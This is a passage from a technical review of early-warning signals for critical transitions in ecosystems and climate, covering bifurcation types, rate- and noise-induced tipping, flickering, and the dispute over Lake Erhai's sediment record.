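Random disturbances keep restarting the damped cycle, so the power spectrum develops a peak at the frequency w rather than shifting towards the lowest frequencies, as it does before a fold. The ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency power is therefore unreliable here. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods that estimate k by fitting a single number to the resemblance between successive measurements also fail, because one number cannot represent both decay and rotation. Fitting several state variables together solves this, but needs more data to reach the same accuracy.

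### Slowing down before harmless changes

All these bifurcations slow recovery, so slower recovery alone does not show that a catastrophic one is near. Kéfi and colleagues tested whether the signals can appear without a bifurcation. In a model of a grazed pasture, they compared three cases that differed only in how much vegetation the land could support. With a high limit, the pasture collapsed at a fold as grazing increased. With an intermediate limit, vegetation declined steeply but continuously. With a low limit, it declined gently and there was no bifurcation. Variance and autocorrelation rose in all three cases, but less steeply in the low-limit case, where the recovery rate fell to a minimum above zero.

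The lake equation behaves the same way. With b = 0.8 the lake has no fold, yet as the inflow rises from zero to 0.21, k drops from 0.8 to 0.15 and variance grows more than fivefold. Then k climbs again as the lake continues to turn green. A manager watching the variance could easily have mistaken its rise for a warning of a critical transition.

The behaviour of the state variable may help to identify the type of bifurcation. Kéfi and colleagues note that a system approaching a fold usually changes little, a species approaching a transcritical bifurcation visibly declines towards zero, and damped cycles precede a Hopf bifurcation. They also argue that slowing is worth detecting even when no catastrophe is coming, because it indicates that the system has become more sensitive to disturbance. This is a reasonable argument for monitoring, but it also means that a rising indicator alone does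 not justify expensive action without evidence of alternative stable states, such as a history of abrupt shifts or a known positive feedback.

### Trying to identify the type

The power spectrum is one way to tell the types apart. Bury and colleagues fitted three curves to it: the shape expected before a fold, the shape expected before a Hopf bifurcation, and a flat line, expected when no transition is approaching. They scored each fit, with a penalty for extra parameters. They also tracked the height of the spectrum's peak, which grows faster than the variance as k falls.

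They tested this on a model of a harvested population, in which more intensive harvesting leads to a fold bifurcation and faster growth leads to a flip bifurcation. After a flip, the population alternates between high and low years. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, can become unstable in the same way. In 98 of 100 simulations of each kind, the method favoured the right family of curve more than 100 time steps before the threshold. The peak also gave a better warning than variance. On a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect, the peak scored 0.83 and variance 0.53 before the fold, where random disturbances shrank along with the population and masked the rise in variance. Before the flip, the scores were 0.98 and 0.96.

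Data from an earlier laboratory experiment by other researchers supported the method. They had kept microscopic animals called rotifers with the algae they eat, in tanks flushed at different rates. The populations were steady at some rates and cycled at others. Near both boundaries between these regimes, the Hopf curve fitted best, although autocorrelation gave no clear signal. In one steady tank, the spectrum peaked at a period of about 19 days, close to that of the cycles that appeared at faster flushing.

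The method can only distinguish oscillating from non-oscillating bifurcations. A fold and a smooth transcritical bifurcation produce the same spectrum, as do supercritical and subcritical Hopf bifurcations, so a manager cannot use the spectrum to judge whether to expect a jump.

Finer distinctions between bifurcations depend on the terms that linearisation drops, which may leave faint traces in the data near a threshold. Bury and colleagues trained a neural network to detect these traces. There are far too few real records to train on, so they generated systems of two state variables, with random coefficients in their equations, used software to find the bifurcations, and simulated each system with noise up to the threshold. This gave 500,000 series of 500 points and 200,000 of 1,500 points. The network learned to sort the series into four classes: fold, Hopf, transcritical and no transition.

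On simulated series held back from training, the network's F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that were right with the share of cases it found, was 84.2 percent for the short series and 88.2 percent for the long ones. The team then applied it to 268 series from three models and three real systems outside the training set. The real data covered ancient climate shifts, losses of oxygen recorded in Mediterranean sediments, and a heated tube that begins to hum. In six of eight comparisons, the network was much better than variance or autocorrelation at telling series that were approaching a transition from those that were not. On the ancient climate data, it was no better than autocorrelation.

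The network usually predicted the expected type of bifurcation as well, although for the heated tube, a Hopf case, it predicted Hopf only slightly more often than fold. These results are impressive because it had never been trained on data from these systems. But the team chose the real records because earlier work had already reported slowing in them, so the test could not show how the network performs on transitions without slowing. The team also did not check whether it can distinguish supercritical from subcritical Hopf bifurcations. Its "Hopf" label covers both, and its "transcritical" label covers both the smooth decline of a pasture and the collapse of support for vaccination, so even a correct label would not always show whether to expect a jump.

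Later tests gave mixed results. Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning*, trained a similar classifier for systems that change in steps, such as yearly populations. It outperformed the usual indicators on simulations and on clusters of beating chick-heart cells whose rhythm underwent a flip bifurcation. Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions*, also report success on real transitions, including rapid climate shifts and population collapses.

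Dylewsky, Lenton and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems*, trained a network on a simulated grid of tiny magnets that switch from disorder to order, then applied it to other systems. Its scores reached 0.94 for a model of spreading desert and 0.97 for one of melting sea ice. On abrupt shifts in four large climate simulations, its scores ranged from 0.90 to below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Dylewsky and colleagues selected those shifts by how abrupt they looked, without knowing the cause, and suggest that many did not involve a bifurcation. The climate simulations are a harder but more realistic test, because a monitoring agency would not know the cause either.

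### Silent catastrophes

Some folds give no visible warning. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, studied a model of a predator that eats only adult prey. The predator population collapses at a fold when its death rate rises to about 0.553. The researchers raised the rate in small steps, simulated 60,000 time units at each, and measured variation and autocorrelation in the predators, adult prey and juvenile prey.

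The predators showed no warning signal before they collapsed. When random disturbances affected the juveniles' death rate, only the juveniles showed a signal. When disturbances affected the adults, or all three groups in unison, no group showed one, and all the autocorrelations fell as the collapse approached.

This happens because a system with several state variables has several recovery rates, each for a particular direction of displacement, and only one of them falls to zero at a fold. In this model, the slow direction lies almost exactly along the axis for juveniles, so the system still recovers quickly when the adults are disturbed. Critical slowing down occurs, but disturbing the adults barely moves the system in that direction.

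Boerlijst and colleagues point out that fisheries often count only older fish and could easily miss such a signal. They also found silent approaches at a second fold in the same model and in a more detailed published model. They conclude that silent catastrophes are not extremely rare, but all three cases come from models, so their frequency in nature is unknown.

Perfect silence requires special alignment. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, calculated what happens when the alignment is only partial. In their model, the measured variable mixes a direction that is approaching a fold with a stable one that recovers at a constant rate β. Let p and q be the strengths of the noise that reach the measured variable from the two directions. Then

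variance = p²/(4√m) + q²/(2β)

Only the part of the variance that contains m grows near the fold, and although it eventually dominates, it may do so too late to give a useful warning. Suppose monitoring begins at m = 0.5, β is 1, and the alarm sounds when variance has risen by 50 percent. If q is zero, the alarm comes at m = 0.22. If q equals p, it comes at 0.10. If q is ten times p, it comes at about 0.0001, when even a tiny disturbance could tip the system. A researcher who ignored the stable part would also think the threshold was further away than it is.

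Extra variables can also amplify a signal. If the disturbances are persistent, variance is proportional to 1/(k(k + β)), where β is now the rate at which a disturbance fades. With β = 0.1, a drop in k from 2 to 0.4 raises the variance 21-fold, compared with fivefold for white noise. But reliable estimates need a longer window under persistent noise, so white noise may still give the more detectable signal. In a system with inertia, the variance of the position rises as the fold approaches, while the variance of the velocity stays constant.

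Choosing the right variable therefore matters as much as choosing the right statistic. In the vaccination model, the number of infected people gave almost no warning by any method, while the share of people who supported vaccination did. Kato and Masuda (2026), in *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, found something similar in simulated networks of oscillators that synchronize as the coupling between them strengthens. In networks of 43 to 217 oscillators, monitoring only three to five gave nearly as good a warning, on two measures of success, as monitoring all of them. However, they chose those few by observing every oscillator with the coupling at 90 percent of its threshold, which a researcher who does not know the threshold cannot arrange.

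If the recovery rate k never falls, monitoring a different variable doesn't help. Alan Hastings and Derin Wysham argued in 2010 that ecological models with complicated dynamics, such as chaotic fluctuations, can shift regime without any of the usual signals. A chaotic population never settles at an equilibrium. As conditions change, its range of fluctuation may expand until it touches the boundary of another regime and the population escapes, although no equilibrium has lost its stability. Mathematicians call these events global bifurcations because they depend on the whole landscape rather than the slope around one point. The growing range of fluctuation may give a warning, but detecting it requires different statistics from those that track recovery.

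## Tipping caused by noise or by the speed of change

A system can also tip while its equilibrium is still stable, because of noise or because conditions change too fast. Neither kind of tipping requires a bifurcation, so the recovery rate k may not fall beforehand.

### A valley that moves too fast

Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, illustrate rate-induced tipping with an equation in which the driver p slides the valley sideways without changing its shape:

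dx/dt = (x + p)² − m

Here m is a fixed positive number. For any constant p, there is a stable equilibrium at x = −p − √m and an unstable one at x = −p + √m. They are always 2√m apart, so no value of p makes them meet. (This is the fold normal form with the sign of x reversed, so a collapse now means that x grows without bound.)

Suppose p rises at a constant rate r. The valley floor and the hilltop both move towards lower x at speed r, and the system has to chase them. Let y = x + p, which measures the system's position relative to the moving valley. Because p changes at rate r,

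dy/dt = dx/dt + r = y² − (m − r)

This equation has a fold at r = m. While r is below m, y has a stable equilibrium at −√(m − r), and the system trails the valley floor at a constant distance. When r is above m, y has no equilibrium. The system falls further behind, passes the hilltop and runs away, although the original equation has a stable equilibrium at every value of p.

The limit is m because the ball moves only as fast as the slope beneath it allows, and the steepest slope between the floor and the hilltop, which is halfway up, equals m. With m = 1, the ball trails the floor by 0.29 at r = 0.5 and by 0.5 at r = 0.75. At r = 1 it trails by 1, which puts it halfway to the hilltop. If the valley moves any faster, the ball can't keep up.

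Real drivers eventually stop changing, and a short burst of fast change is less dangerous than a long one. Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, studied the same equation with m = 1 and a driver that rises along an S-shaped curve from 0 to 3. Without noise, the system tips only if the driver's peak speed exceeds 3, which is three times the limit for steady change. If p rises by less than 2√m in total, no speed can tip the system, because the hilltop never reaches the place where the ball started.

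For a similar reason, an increase in nutrients that stops short of the fold can't tip the lake, however fast it happens. With b = 0.52, the lake equation's clear state is always at or below 0.314, and the hilltop is always at or above that value.

Ashwin and colleagues also simulated a simple model of the Earth's temperature in which ice reflects sunlight. They changed the planet's reflectivity between the same two settings at different speeds. At a rate constant of 0.18 per year, the temperature moved away from its equilibrium and came back, but at 0.19 it never returned.

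### Peat that heats itself

Peat soils may be a physical example of tipping caused by the speed of change. The microbes that break down peat release heat and work faster when warm. In 2011 Sebastian Wieczorek and colleagues analysed a model of this feedback, building on earlier work by Catherine Luke and Peter Cox. As Ritchie and Sieber summarise it, the soil has a stable state at every fixed air temperature and returns to it from any starting point. But if the air warms faster than a critical rate, the soil releases a sharp burst of carbon, which Luke and Cox called the compost-bomb instability.

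The stable state exists at every temperature because, in the long run, microbes can consume only as much carbon as dead plants supply, which limits the heat they produce. If the air warms slowly, the soil's carbon store shrinks as the microbes speed up. If the air warms quickly, the microbes speed up while the store is still large, and they produce heat faster than it can escape.

The soil has only one equilibrium and eventually returns to it, but by then the carbon is in the air. Evidence that a system has only one stable state therefore doesn't rule out rate-induced tipping or the lasting damage it can do.

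*Rate-Induced Tipping to Metastable Zombie Fires* (2022) gives the Luke and Cox model a more realistic description of microbial activity. Under realistic scenarios of global warming and summer heatwaves, the model soil then tips into a hot state that is long-lasting but not permanently stable. This model result does not show that any particular peatland is close to its critical rate.

### Pollinators that have not yet recovered

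The critical rate also depends on where the system starts. In *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks*, Panahi, Do and colleagues (2023) simulated ten real networks of plants and their pollinators, each with 22 to 95 species. For each, they chose 100,000 starting states from which all species would survive if conditions stayed constant. They then raised the pollinators' death rate steadily from one fixed value to another and counted how many of these states now led to extinction.

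In all ten networks, the share that collapsed followed the same formula. If T is the time that the change takes, then

probability of collapse = B·exp(−CT)

B, the share that collapses if the change is instantaneous, ranged from 0.07 for a South African network to 0.88 for an Argentine one. C ranged from 0.05 to 0.19. Panahi and colleagues conclude that slowing environmental change may not be enough, because only a rate of practically zero would prevent tipping.

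The formula does not support such a strong conclusion. For the Argentine network, where C is 0.12, the probability is 88 percent if the change is instantaneous, 8 percent if it takes 20 time units, and less than 0.1 percent if it takes 60. Slowing the change greatly lowers the probability once the change takes several times longer than 1/C, which is about eight time units here.

Many of the communities started far from equilibrium, as if a drought had just struck, and collapsed because the boundary between survival and extinction moved past them before they had recovered. This mechanism also differs from one in which a system lags behind its moving equilibrium. Panahi and colleagues argue that ecosystems are often far from equilibrium, which is plausible, but they drew their starting states evenly from all possible states. Real communities probably spend more time near equilibrium, so the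 percentages are not forecasts.

### How long noise takes to cause a jump

If the valley neither moves nor flattens, the system jumps only when enough random kicks push in the same direction. The average wait for a jump depends on the barrier, which is the height of the hilltop above the valley floor.

For the fold normal form, dx/dt = m − x², the potential is V(x) = x³/3 − mx, because minus its slope gives the right side of the equation. At the stable equilibrium, x = √m, the potential is −(2/3)m^1.5. At the unstable one, x = −√m, it is +(2/3)m^1.5. The barrier is the difference:

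barrier = (4/3)m^1.5

The standard estimate of the waiting time is Kramers' formula, which Ritchie and Sieber use for m = 1. It applies when the barrier is high compared with s²/2, where s is the strength of the noise. For general m it becomes

mean waiting time ≈ (π/√m)·exp(8m^1.5/(3s²))

The exponent is the barrier divided by s²/2, so small changes in the barrier have large effects. The table uses a noise strength of 0.4.

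| Distance to fold m | Barrier | Mean waiting time | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | about 54 million | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | about 1,600 | 0.057 |

Halving the distance to the fold shortens the average wait about 34,000-fold but raises the variance by only 41 percent. The wait is just as sensitive to the noise. At m = 1, making the noise 25 percent stronger cuts the average wait from 54 million time units to about 135,000. Estimating the risk from a record would therefore require very accurate values of both m and s.

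If m stays constant, the recovery rate, variance and autocorrelation do not change until the jump begins, so there is no trend to detect. The climb over the hilltop usually lasts only a few multiples of 1/k. The chance of a jump in the next time unit also does not depend on how long the system has gone without one, so the past record does not help predict when it will happen. Some researchers have described grokking, a neural network's delayed and sudden move from memorising its training data to generalising, as an escape of this kind.

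Records of past jumps can still appear to contain a warning. A researcher who studies only systems that tipped is selecting cases where the last few random kicks happened to push the same way, and such a run can look like slowing down. A second paper by Ritchie and Sieber, *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016), raises this concern about tests on ancient climate shifts. It cites simulations by Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings in which the usual indicators gave more false alarms for systems that had tipped purely by chance.

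### When noise and a threshold act together

A slow driver and random noise usually act at the same time. As the driver lowers the barrier, the waiting time shrinks until the system is likely to escape before it reaches the fold. Suppose m falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 10,000 time units, with the same noise strength of 0.4. By the formula above, about half of such systems will have tipped by the time m reaches 0.46, when the variance has risen by only about 47 percent. The signals are still useful because they show that the barrier is shrinking, even though the exact time of tipping depends on noise. If the neighbouring valley is also shallow, noise may carry the system back and forth, which is called flickering.

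The review Global Tipping Points (2023) describes noise-induced tipping as generally unpredictable, but notes that random events can more easily tip a system that is losing resilience near a bifurcation.

Noise can tip a system before its driver reaches a fold, but faster change in the driver delays tipping. Noise has less time to cause an early escape, and the driver moves further past the fold before the system has moved far from its original state. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) describes this delay and adds that noise makes the tipping point vary widely from one run to the next. Ashwin and colleagues point out that a system may avoid tipping altogether if the driver moves fast enough through a dangerous range and out the other side.

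### The disputed Greenland warmings

During the last ice age, Greenland repeatedly warmed by many degrees within a few decades and then cooled over centuries. Researchers know these Dansgaard-Oeschger events mainly from the chemistry of ice cores. The theory predicts a trend in the centuries before each event if a bifurcation caused it, but not if noise did.

In 2008, Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues interpreted rising autocorrelation before ancient climate shifts as evidence of approaching bifurcations. Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen disagreed in 2010, arguing that variance and autocorrelation must both rise before a fold. In the Greenland record they found no rise in variance and no clear pattern in autocorrelation. They concluded that noise had triggered the Dansgaard-Oeschger events, which would make the events unpredictable.

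The strength of their argument depends on how well the record can reveal a trend. Suppose the climate normally recovers from a disturbance in about 5 years, but takes 10 years before an event. With one measurement every 20 years, the autocorrelation between successive measurements rises from 0.02 to 0.14. With one every 5 years, it rises from 0.37 to 0.61, and there are four times as many measurements to estimate it from. Each ice sample also averages the climate over the years it covers, so a coarse record loses much of the variance of faster fluctuations.

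In 2018 Niklas Boers analysed a Greenland record sampled every 5 years, where earlier studies had used 20-year sampling. He reported significant warning signals before some of the events, in fluctuations lasting roughly 10 to 50 years. This weakens the case for noise alone, since earlier studies may have missed the signals because their data were too coarse. It does not establish a bifurcation, because choosing which fluctuations to examine gives more chances to find a trend, and the events studied are all ones where a transition happened. Noise and an approaching bifurcation could also have acted together. If the climate state was slowly losing stability and noise tipped it before it reached the bifurcation, signals would appear before some events but not others.

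### Whether rate-induced tipping gives a warning

Ashwin and colleagues see no reason to expect the usual signals before rate-induced tipping, since no equilibrium loses stability. They make an exception for cases like the steadily moving valley, where a change of coordinates reveals a bifurcation. The recovery rate k in those coordinates is 2√(m − r), so it falls towards zero if the driver slowly accelerates and r approaches m. Recovery slows because the system lags further behind the valley floor, up the side of the valley, where the pull back increases less steeply with distance.

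Ritchie and Sieber tested whether early-warning indicators help when the change is brief. They added weak noise to the S-shaped shift and set its speed about 6 percent below the critical value, so that only noise could cause tipping. About 36 percent of the simulated systems tipped. Autocorrelation had only just begun to rise when the valley was moving fastest, and variance rose later. But tipping was most likely about 1.5 time units after the fastest movement, when the valley had almost stopped, because systems tend to linger near the hilltop before falling. Both indicators therefore rose before most of the tipping occurred.

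This warning would be hard to use because it comes only about three recovery times before the most likely moment of tipping. Ritchie and Sieber calculated the indicators at each instant from the probabilities of all possible histories, but a monitoring agency has one history and must average over a time window. A window long enough to give a steady estimate would be much longer than the warning time. The result also comes from a model with one state variable, and Ritchie and Sieber note that it still has to be extended to systems with several.

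### A method that follows the driver as well

In *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping*, Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026) try to detect the failure to keep up directly. Their method uses an idea that the mathematician Bernard Koopman published in 1931. The future of a nonlinear system follows a linear rule if one tracks a large enough collection of functions of the state, such as its square, instead of the state itself.

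The full collection is usually infinite, so Nathaniel and colleagues choose a limited set, such as the last 20 measurements, or train a small neural network to find one. They fit the linear rule that best predicts the next values from the present ones and keep only its main components. They then calculate the residual, which is the simplified rule's prediction error, in a moving window.

Near a bifurcation, the residual should grow because disturbances last longer and are harder to summarise with a few components. For rate-induced tipping, Nathaniel and colleagues add the driver to the collection. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the residual has a lower bound that increases with any movement of the equilibrium that the simplified rule fails to capture.

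They tested the method on four simple models, two with bifurcations and two with rate-induced tipping. One of the rate-induced models was the noisy moving valley that Ritchie and Sieber had used. In both rate-induced models, autocorrelation and variance increased whether or not the system tipped, so they could not reliably distinguish the systems that tipped from those that didn't. The residual increased much more in the systems that tipped. The same happened in a simplified model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north.

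These comparisons are less convincing than they look. In all three rate-induced tests, the driver moved at least twice as fast in the runs that tipped as in the others, and this was the only planned difference. Measuring the driver's speed would therefore have separated the groups perfectly. A harder test would compare runs with the same driver in which noise tipped some systems but not others.

A set of ten runs of a NASA climate model comes closer to that, because all ten follow one emissions scenario. The Atlantic circulation stayed strong or recovered in eight runs and weakened markedly in two. Nathaniel and colleagues used the flow of sea ice through the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, as the driver. The residual rose earlier and more strongly in the two weakening runs, with a marked increase around 2150, while autocorrelation showed no consistent rise. But only two runs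 weakened, and an earlier study of the same ten runs had already linked this sea ice to the weakening. When Nathaniel and colleagues instead used the depth of ocean mixing in four other regions, some choices separated the runs less clearly. An agency monitoring the real ocean would have to choose the right driver in advance.

The method also did well on five real records, including a population of cyanobacteria under increasing light and the 1996 power blackout in western North America. All five ended in a transition, so they can't show how often the method raises false alarms. Nathaniel and colleagues did not present any of the five transitions as rate-induced.

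They also acknowledge that the rise in the residual in the simplified Atlantic model is hard to interpret without runs that did not tip, and the real Atlantic cannot be rerun for comparison. They give an example in which the method gives no signal. In a simple linear system with a steadily rising driver, the system lags further behind its equilibrium the faster the driver moves. But the fitted rule describes both the system and the driver exactly, so the residual stays at zero however large the lag becomes.

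## Flickering between two states

Flickering occurs when a system briefly enters an alternative state several times before a lasting shift. A lake may turn green for one summer, clear, turn green again for three years, and eventually stop recovering. This happens when disturbances are large enough to push the system over the barrier between two stable states. Critical slowing down occurs while a system stays in one state, but a flickering system moves repeatedly between states, often long before either has disappeared.

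### Why the visits get longer

In the lake equation with b = 0.52, the clear and turbid states both exist at inflows between about 0.02 and 0.0735. The table gives the smallest sudden change in phosphorus that moves the lake from one state to the other.

| Inflow a | Rise that turns a clear lake turbid | Fall that turns a turbid lake clear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
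| 0.07 | 0.16 | 1.02 |

At an inflow of 0.03, only a rare disturbance turns the lake green, and a smaller one can clear it again. As inflow rises, the lake turns green more easily and clears less easily, so green periods become more frequent and last longer until the lake stays green. This change can be rapid because the average wait for a jump depends exponentially on the height of the barrier between the two states.

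Dakos, van Nes and Scheffer (2013), in *Flickering as an early warning signal*, simulated a similar lake model with disturbances proportional to the amount of phosphorus in the water. A turbid lake therefore received larger disturbances than a clear one, which helped it to become clear again. They raised the phosphorus input from 0.25 to 0.75 over 2,000 time steps and repeated the simulation 200 times at each of two noise strengths. With weak noise, the lake stayed clear until the input was very close to the fold, at about 0.66. With noise five times stronger, it began to flicker at around step 800, when the input was 0.45, about 840 steps before the input reached the fold.

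They also produced flickering by holding the input halfway through the range in which both states exist and gradually strengthening the noise. Once the noise was about three times its starting strength, the lake began to cross between the valleys. A lake that starts to flicker may therefore be receiving more fertiliser, or the same amount under worse storms. Cutting fertiliser use would help in both cases by making the clear valley deeper, but it would remove the cause only in the first.

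Flickering also depends on how well the parts of a system are connected. In a preliminary test on a spatial model, Dakos and colleagues found that strongly connected patches shifted together instead of flickering one by one. Individual patches flickered only when connections were weak, and the whole system then changed gradually.

### What flickering does to the statistics

A simple calculation shows most of the effects. Ignore the small fluctuations within each state and treat the system as jumping between two levels a distance D apart. If it spends a share p of its time at the upper level, then

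variance = p(1 − p)D²

skewness = (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p))

| Share of time in the upper state | Variance, as a multiple of D² | Skewness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 6.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 4.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | −1.5 |

Variance rises until the system divides its time equally between the two states. Skewness jumps when the first rare visits occur and then falls as they become common. A record that begins before the flickering will show skewness rising at first, while one that begins later will show it falling. The distribution of the measurements is lopsided early on and later has two peaks, one for each state. (If the alternative state is the lower one, as when vegetation collapses, the signs of the skewness are reversed.)

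Autocorrelation can move in either direction. Suppose the system stays in its original state for A years on average and in the other for B years, and the jumps come at random. The correlation between measurements Δt years apart is then

exp(−(1/A + 1/B)Δt)

With yearly measurements, stays averaging 10 years in the original state and visits averaging 2.5 years to the other give an autocorrelation of 0.61 between successive measurements. If the original state weakens, so that stays shorten to 5 years and visits lengthen to 10, the autocorrelation rises to 0.74. If stronger storms instead shorten stays to 2 years and visits to 1, it falls to 0.22. Sparse sampling hides much of the correlation, which drops to 0.08 in the first case if measurements are five years apart.

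The simulations by Dakos and colleagues behaved much the same way. Standard deviation rose before the first jumps, while autocorrelation and skewness hardly changed until the jumps began, then climbed steeply. Skewness peaked and fell while standard deviation was still rising. These patterns were clear across 200 runs, but in a single run only standard deviation showed a readable trend, because autocorrelation and skewness were too erratic.

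### Methods for systems that jump

Potential analysis uses the visits to reconstruct the shape of the valleys. A system spends most of its time near valley floors and little near hilltops, so the record itself contains information about the surface. If the noise has the same strength s everywhere, the potential is

V(x) = −(s²/2)·ln p(x) + a constant

where p(x) is now the share of measurements near x. The researcher takes a window of the record, smooths the measurements into a curve for p(x), applies the formula and counts the valleys. The window then moves along the record to show whether a second valley is appearing. If the system is at the valley floor 20 times as often as at the hilltop, the barrier is ln 20, or about 3, in units of s²/2. The average wait for a jump is roughly proportional to the same ratio, so the method also gives an idea of how secure each state is.

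Livina, Kwasniok and Lenton (2010) introduced a version that fits a polynomial to the potential and infers the number of valleys from the polynomial's degree, in *Potential analysis reveals changing number of climate states during the last 60 kyr*. A polynomial of degree two has one valley, while one of degree four can have two. They applied the method to Greenland ice cores and found that the number of climate states fell from two to one some time before the coldest part of the last ice age, which lasted from about 23,000 to 19,000 years ago.

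The method can find an alternative state only if the system has visited it. In simulations by Dakos and colleagues, it located the clear state accurately and found evidence of a turbid one, but only when the lake was well inside the range where both exist. When increasing noise caused the flickering, the method also found several valleys that did not exist. Dakos and colleagues acknowledge that their results were easier to interpret because they knew the two true states in advance. Two peaks could also come from the driver. For example, a lake fed by a river that alternates between wet and dry years might have two typical phosphorus levels but only one stable state at any given inflow.

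Tests for changing variance look for large fluctuations that arrive in clusters. The researcher fits a model that predicts each measurement from the one before, squares the prediction errors, and checks whether large squared errors tend to follow one another. A lake that moves in and out of a more variable state produces such clusters, while steady noise does not, even when it is strong. But several stormy years followed by several calm ones also produce clusters, so the test doesn't identify the cause.

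Quickest detection is designed to raise an alarm as soon as possible after a system changes. It uses one model of normal behaviour and one of behaviour near a threshold, and calculates how many times as likely each new measurement is under the second model as under the first. Suppose displacements have a variance of 1 normally and 4 near the threshold. A displacement of 3 is then about 15 times as likely near the threshold, while one of 0.5 is only about half as likely. The method keeps a running score, adding 1 at each measurement and then multiplying the total by this ratio. If the alarm is set to sound at a score of 100, false alarms will be at least 100 measurements apart on average, provided the model of normal behaviour is correct. Doncaster, Alonso Chávez and colleagues (2016), in *Early warning of critical transitions in biodiversity from compositional disorder*, point out that the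 method requires a reasonable understanding of the system, which researchers often lack for real ecosystems.

### The sediment of Lake Erhai

The best-known claim of flickering in a real ecosystem concerns Lake Erhai in Yunnan, south-western China. In *Flickering gives early warning signals of a critical transition to a eutrophic lake state*, Wang, Dearing, Langdon and colleagues (2012) used the lake's sediment to reconstruct changes that nobody had measured at the time. They studied the remains of diatoms, single-celled algae whose glassy shells sink and survive in the mud. Diatom species tolerate different nutrient levels, so the mix of species in each layer reflects the state of the water.

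Doncaster and colleagues, four of whom had worked on the 2012 study, describe the diatom record from the deepest part of the lake, about 21 metres down. Researchers dated half-centimetre slices of the sediment using radioactive lead and caesium. The 126 samples contain 156 species. *Fragilaria crotonensis*, a species typical of nutrient-rich water, began to increase around 1960. In 2001 diatom diversity dropped abruptly, and for much of the remaining eight years of the record it stayed below the range forecast from earlier data. Midge larvae in a separate core also changed at about that time.

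Wang and colleagues combined the diatom record with a mathematical model and data on the lake and the land that drains into it. In both the record and the model, variance rose while autocorrelation and skewness fell, starting 10 to 30 years before the shift. They interpreted this as flickering because critical slowing down should raise autocorrelation. The two-level calculation supports that reading if visits to the nutrient-rich state had already begun by the start of the period and then became more frequent. Wang and colleagues concluded that large outside disturbances may make warnings in real lakes stronger and easier to find than researchers had thought, even in sparse data.

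### The dispute over data processing

Carstensen, Telford and Birks (2013), in *Diatom flickering prior to regime shift*, accepted that flickering may precede some shifts but questioned whether the Erhai diatoms showed it. They suggested that the pattern might come more from how Wang and colleagues processed the data than from the diatoms.

This concern is justified for sediment records. The weight of newer mud compresses older layers, so a slice from deep in the core usually covers more years than one near the top. By Doncaster and colleagues' dates, a slice of the Erhai core covers about three years before 1937 and about two between 1937 and 1968. Researchers often interpolate such a record to space its points evenly. *What is the robustness of early warning signals to temporal aggregation?* (2015), a simulation study of sediment records, cites Carstensen and colleagues for the point that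 interpolation can distort a record's statistics.

Interpolation can produce two of the three Erhai trends, rising variance and falling autocorrelation, even if the lake's behavior never changes. Suppose yearly diatom values are independent, with a variance of 1. Deep in the core, each slice averages three years, and a researcher fills in the missing years with straight lines between slices. The resulting yearly series has a variance of 0.23 and an autocorrelation of 0.84. Near the top, each slice covers one year and needs no interpolation, so the variance is 1 and the autocorrelation is 0.

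The fall in skewness is harder to explain in this way. Averaging pulls skewness towards zero, so the newer, less averaged slices should be more skewed in the same direction as the yearly values. Skewness would fall only if the yearly values were negatively skewed. The fall is also uncertain, because Doncaster and colleagues report that the skewness of diatom diversity rose in the decade or more before 2001. The direction of the trend may therefore depend on how researchers summarise the species counts.

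Wang and colleagues replied in the same volume of *Nature*. The objection about spacing has remained influential, including among the original authors. Doncaster and colleagues cite Carstensen and colleagues for the point that the usual indicators need equal time intervals, which lake sediments often cannot provide. More recently, Asena, Perry and Wilmshurst, in *Information loss in palaeoecological data from process and observer error*, also warn that interpolation can create false positives. In their simulated cores, wider gaps between samples distorted the results more than mixing of the mud or counting fewer fossils did, although they tested different statistics from those used at Erhai.

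Compression alone may be less of a problem. In *Can we detect ecosystem critical transitions and signals of changing resilience from paleo-ecological records?*, Taranu, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) simulated 400 years of lake history, then mixed, compressed and sliced it like a real core. When the simulated lake had no critical transition, compression did not create a false rise in variance, which instead fell slightly towards the present. They analysed the slices without interpolating between them, so the objection about interpolation remains.

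Their simulations of flickering lakes cast more doubt on the Erhai interpretation. The rise in variance remained after conversion to a sediment core, but the autocorrelation signal largely disappeared. *What is the robustness of early warning signals to temporal aggregation?* (2015) reports a similar result. In 200 simulated flickering records, the rise in standard deviation was still detectable when each data point averaged five consecutive values, but the rise in autocorrelation was lost when each point averaged only two. Wang and colleagues relied on autocorrelation, the statistic that sediment preserves worst, to distinguish flickering from slowing down.

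Doncaster and colleagues looked for a signal that does not need evenly spaced data. They measured how unpredictable the mixture of species was from one slice to the next and compared this with the number and balance of species. In the Erhai diatoms, the correlation between these measures was 0.24 up to 1937 and −0.51 between 1937 and 1968. It stayed negative until 2001. The negative correlation also appeared, though it was only just significant, when they merged recent slices to make the spacing roughly equal. They interpreted it as a sign that dominant, slowly reproducing species were crowding out rarer ones before collapsing themselves.

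The evidence for an abrupt change in Erhai around 2001 is therefore strong, and the diatom community was probably changing for decades beforehand. Flickering is much less certain, because data processing could partly explain the statistics that suggest it. Flickering also requires two stable states, and Doncaster and colleagues say they have too little information on drivers and hysteresis to identify the type of transition.

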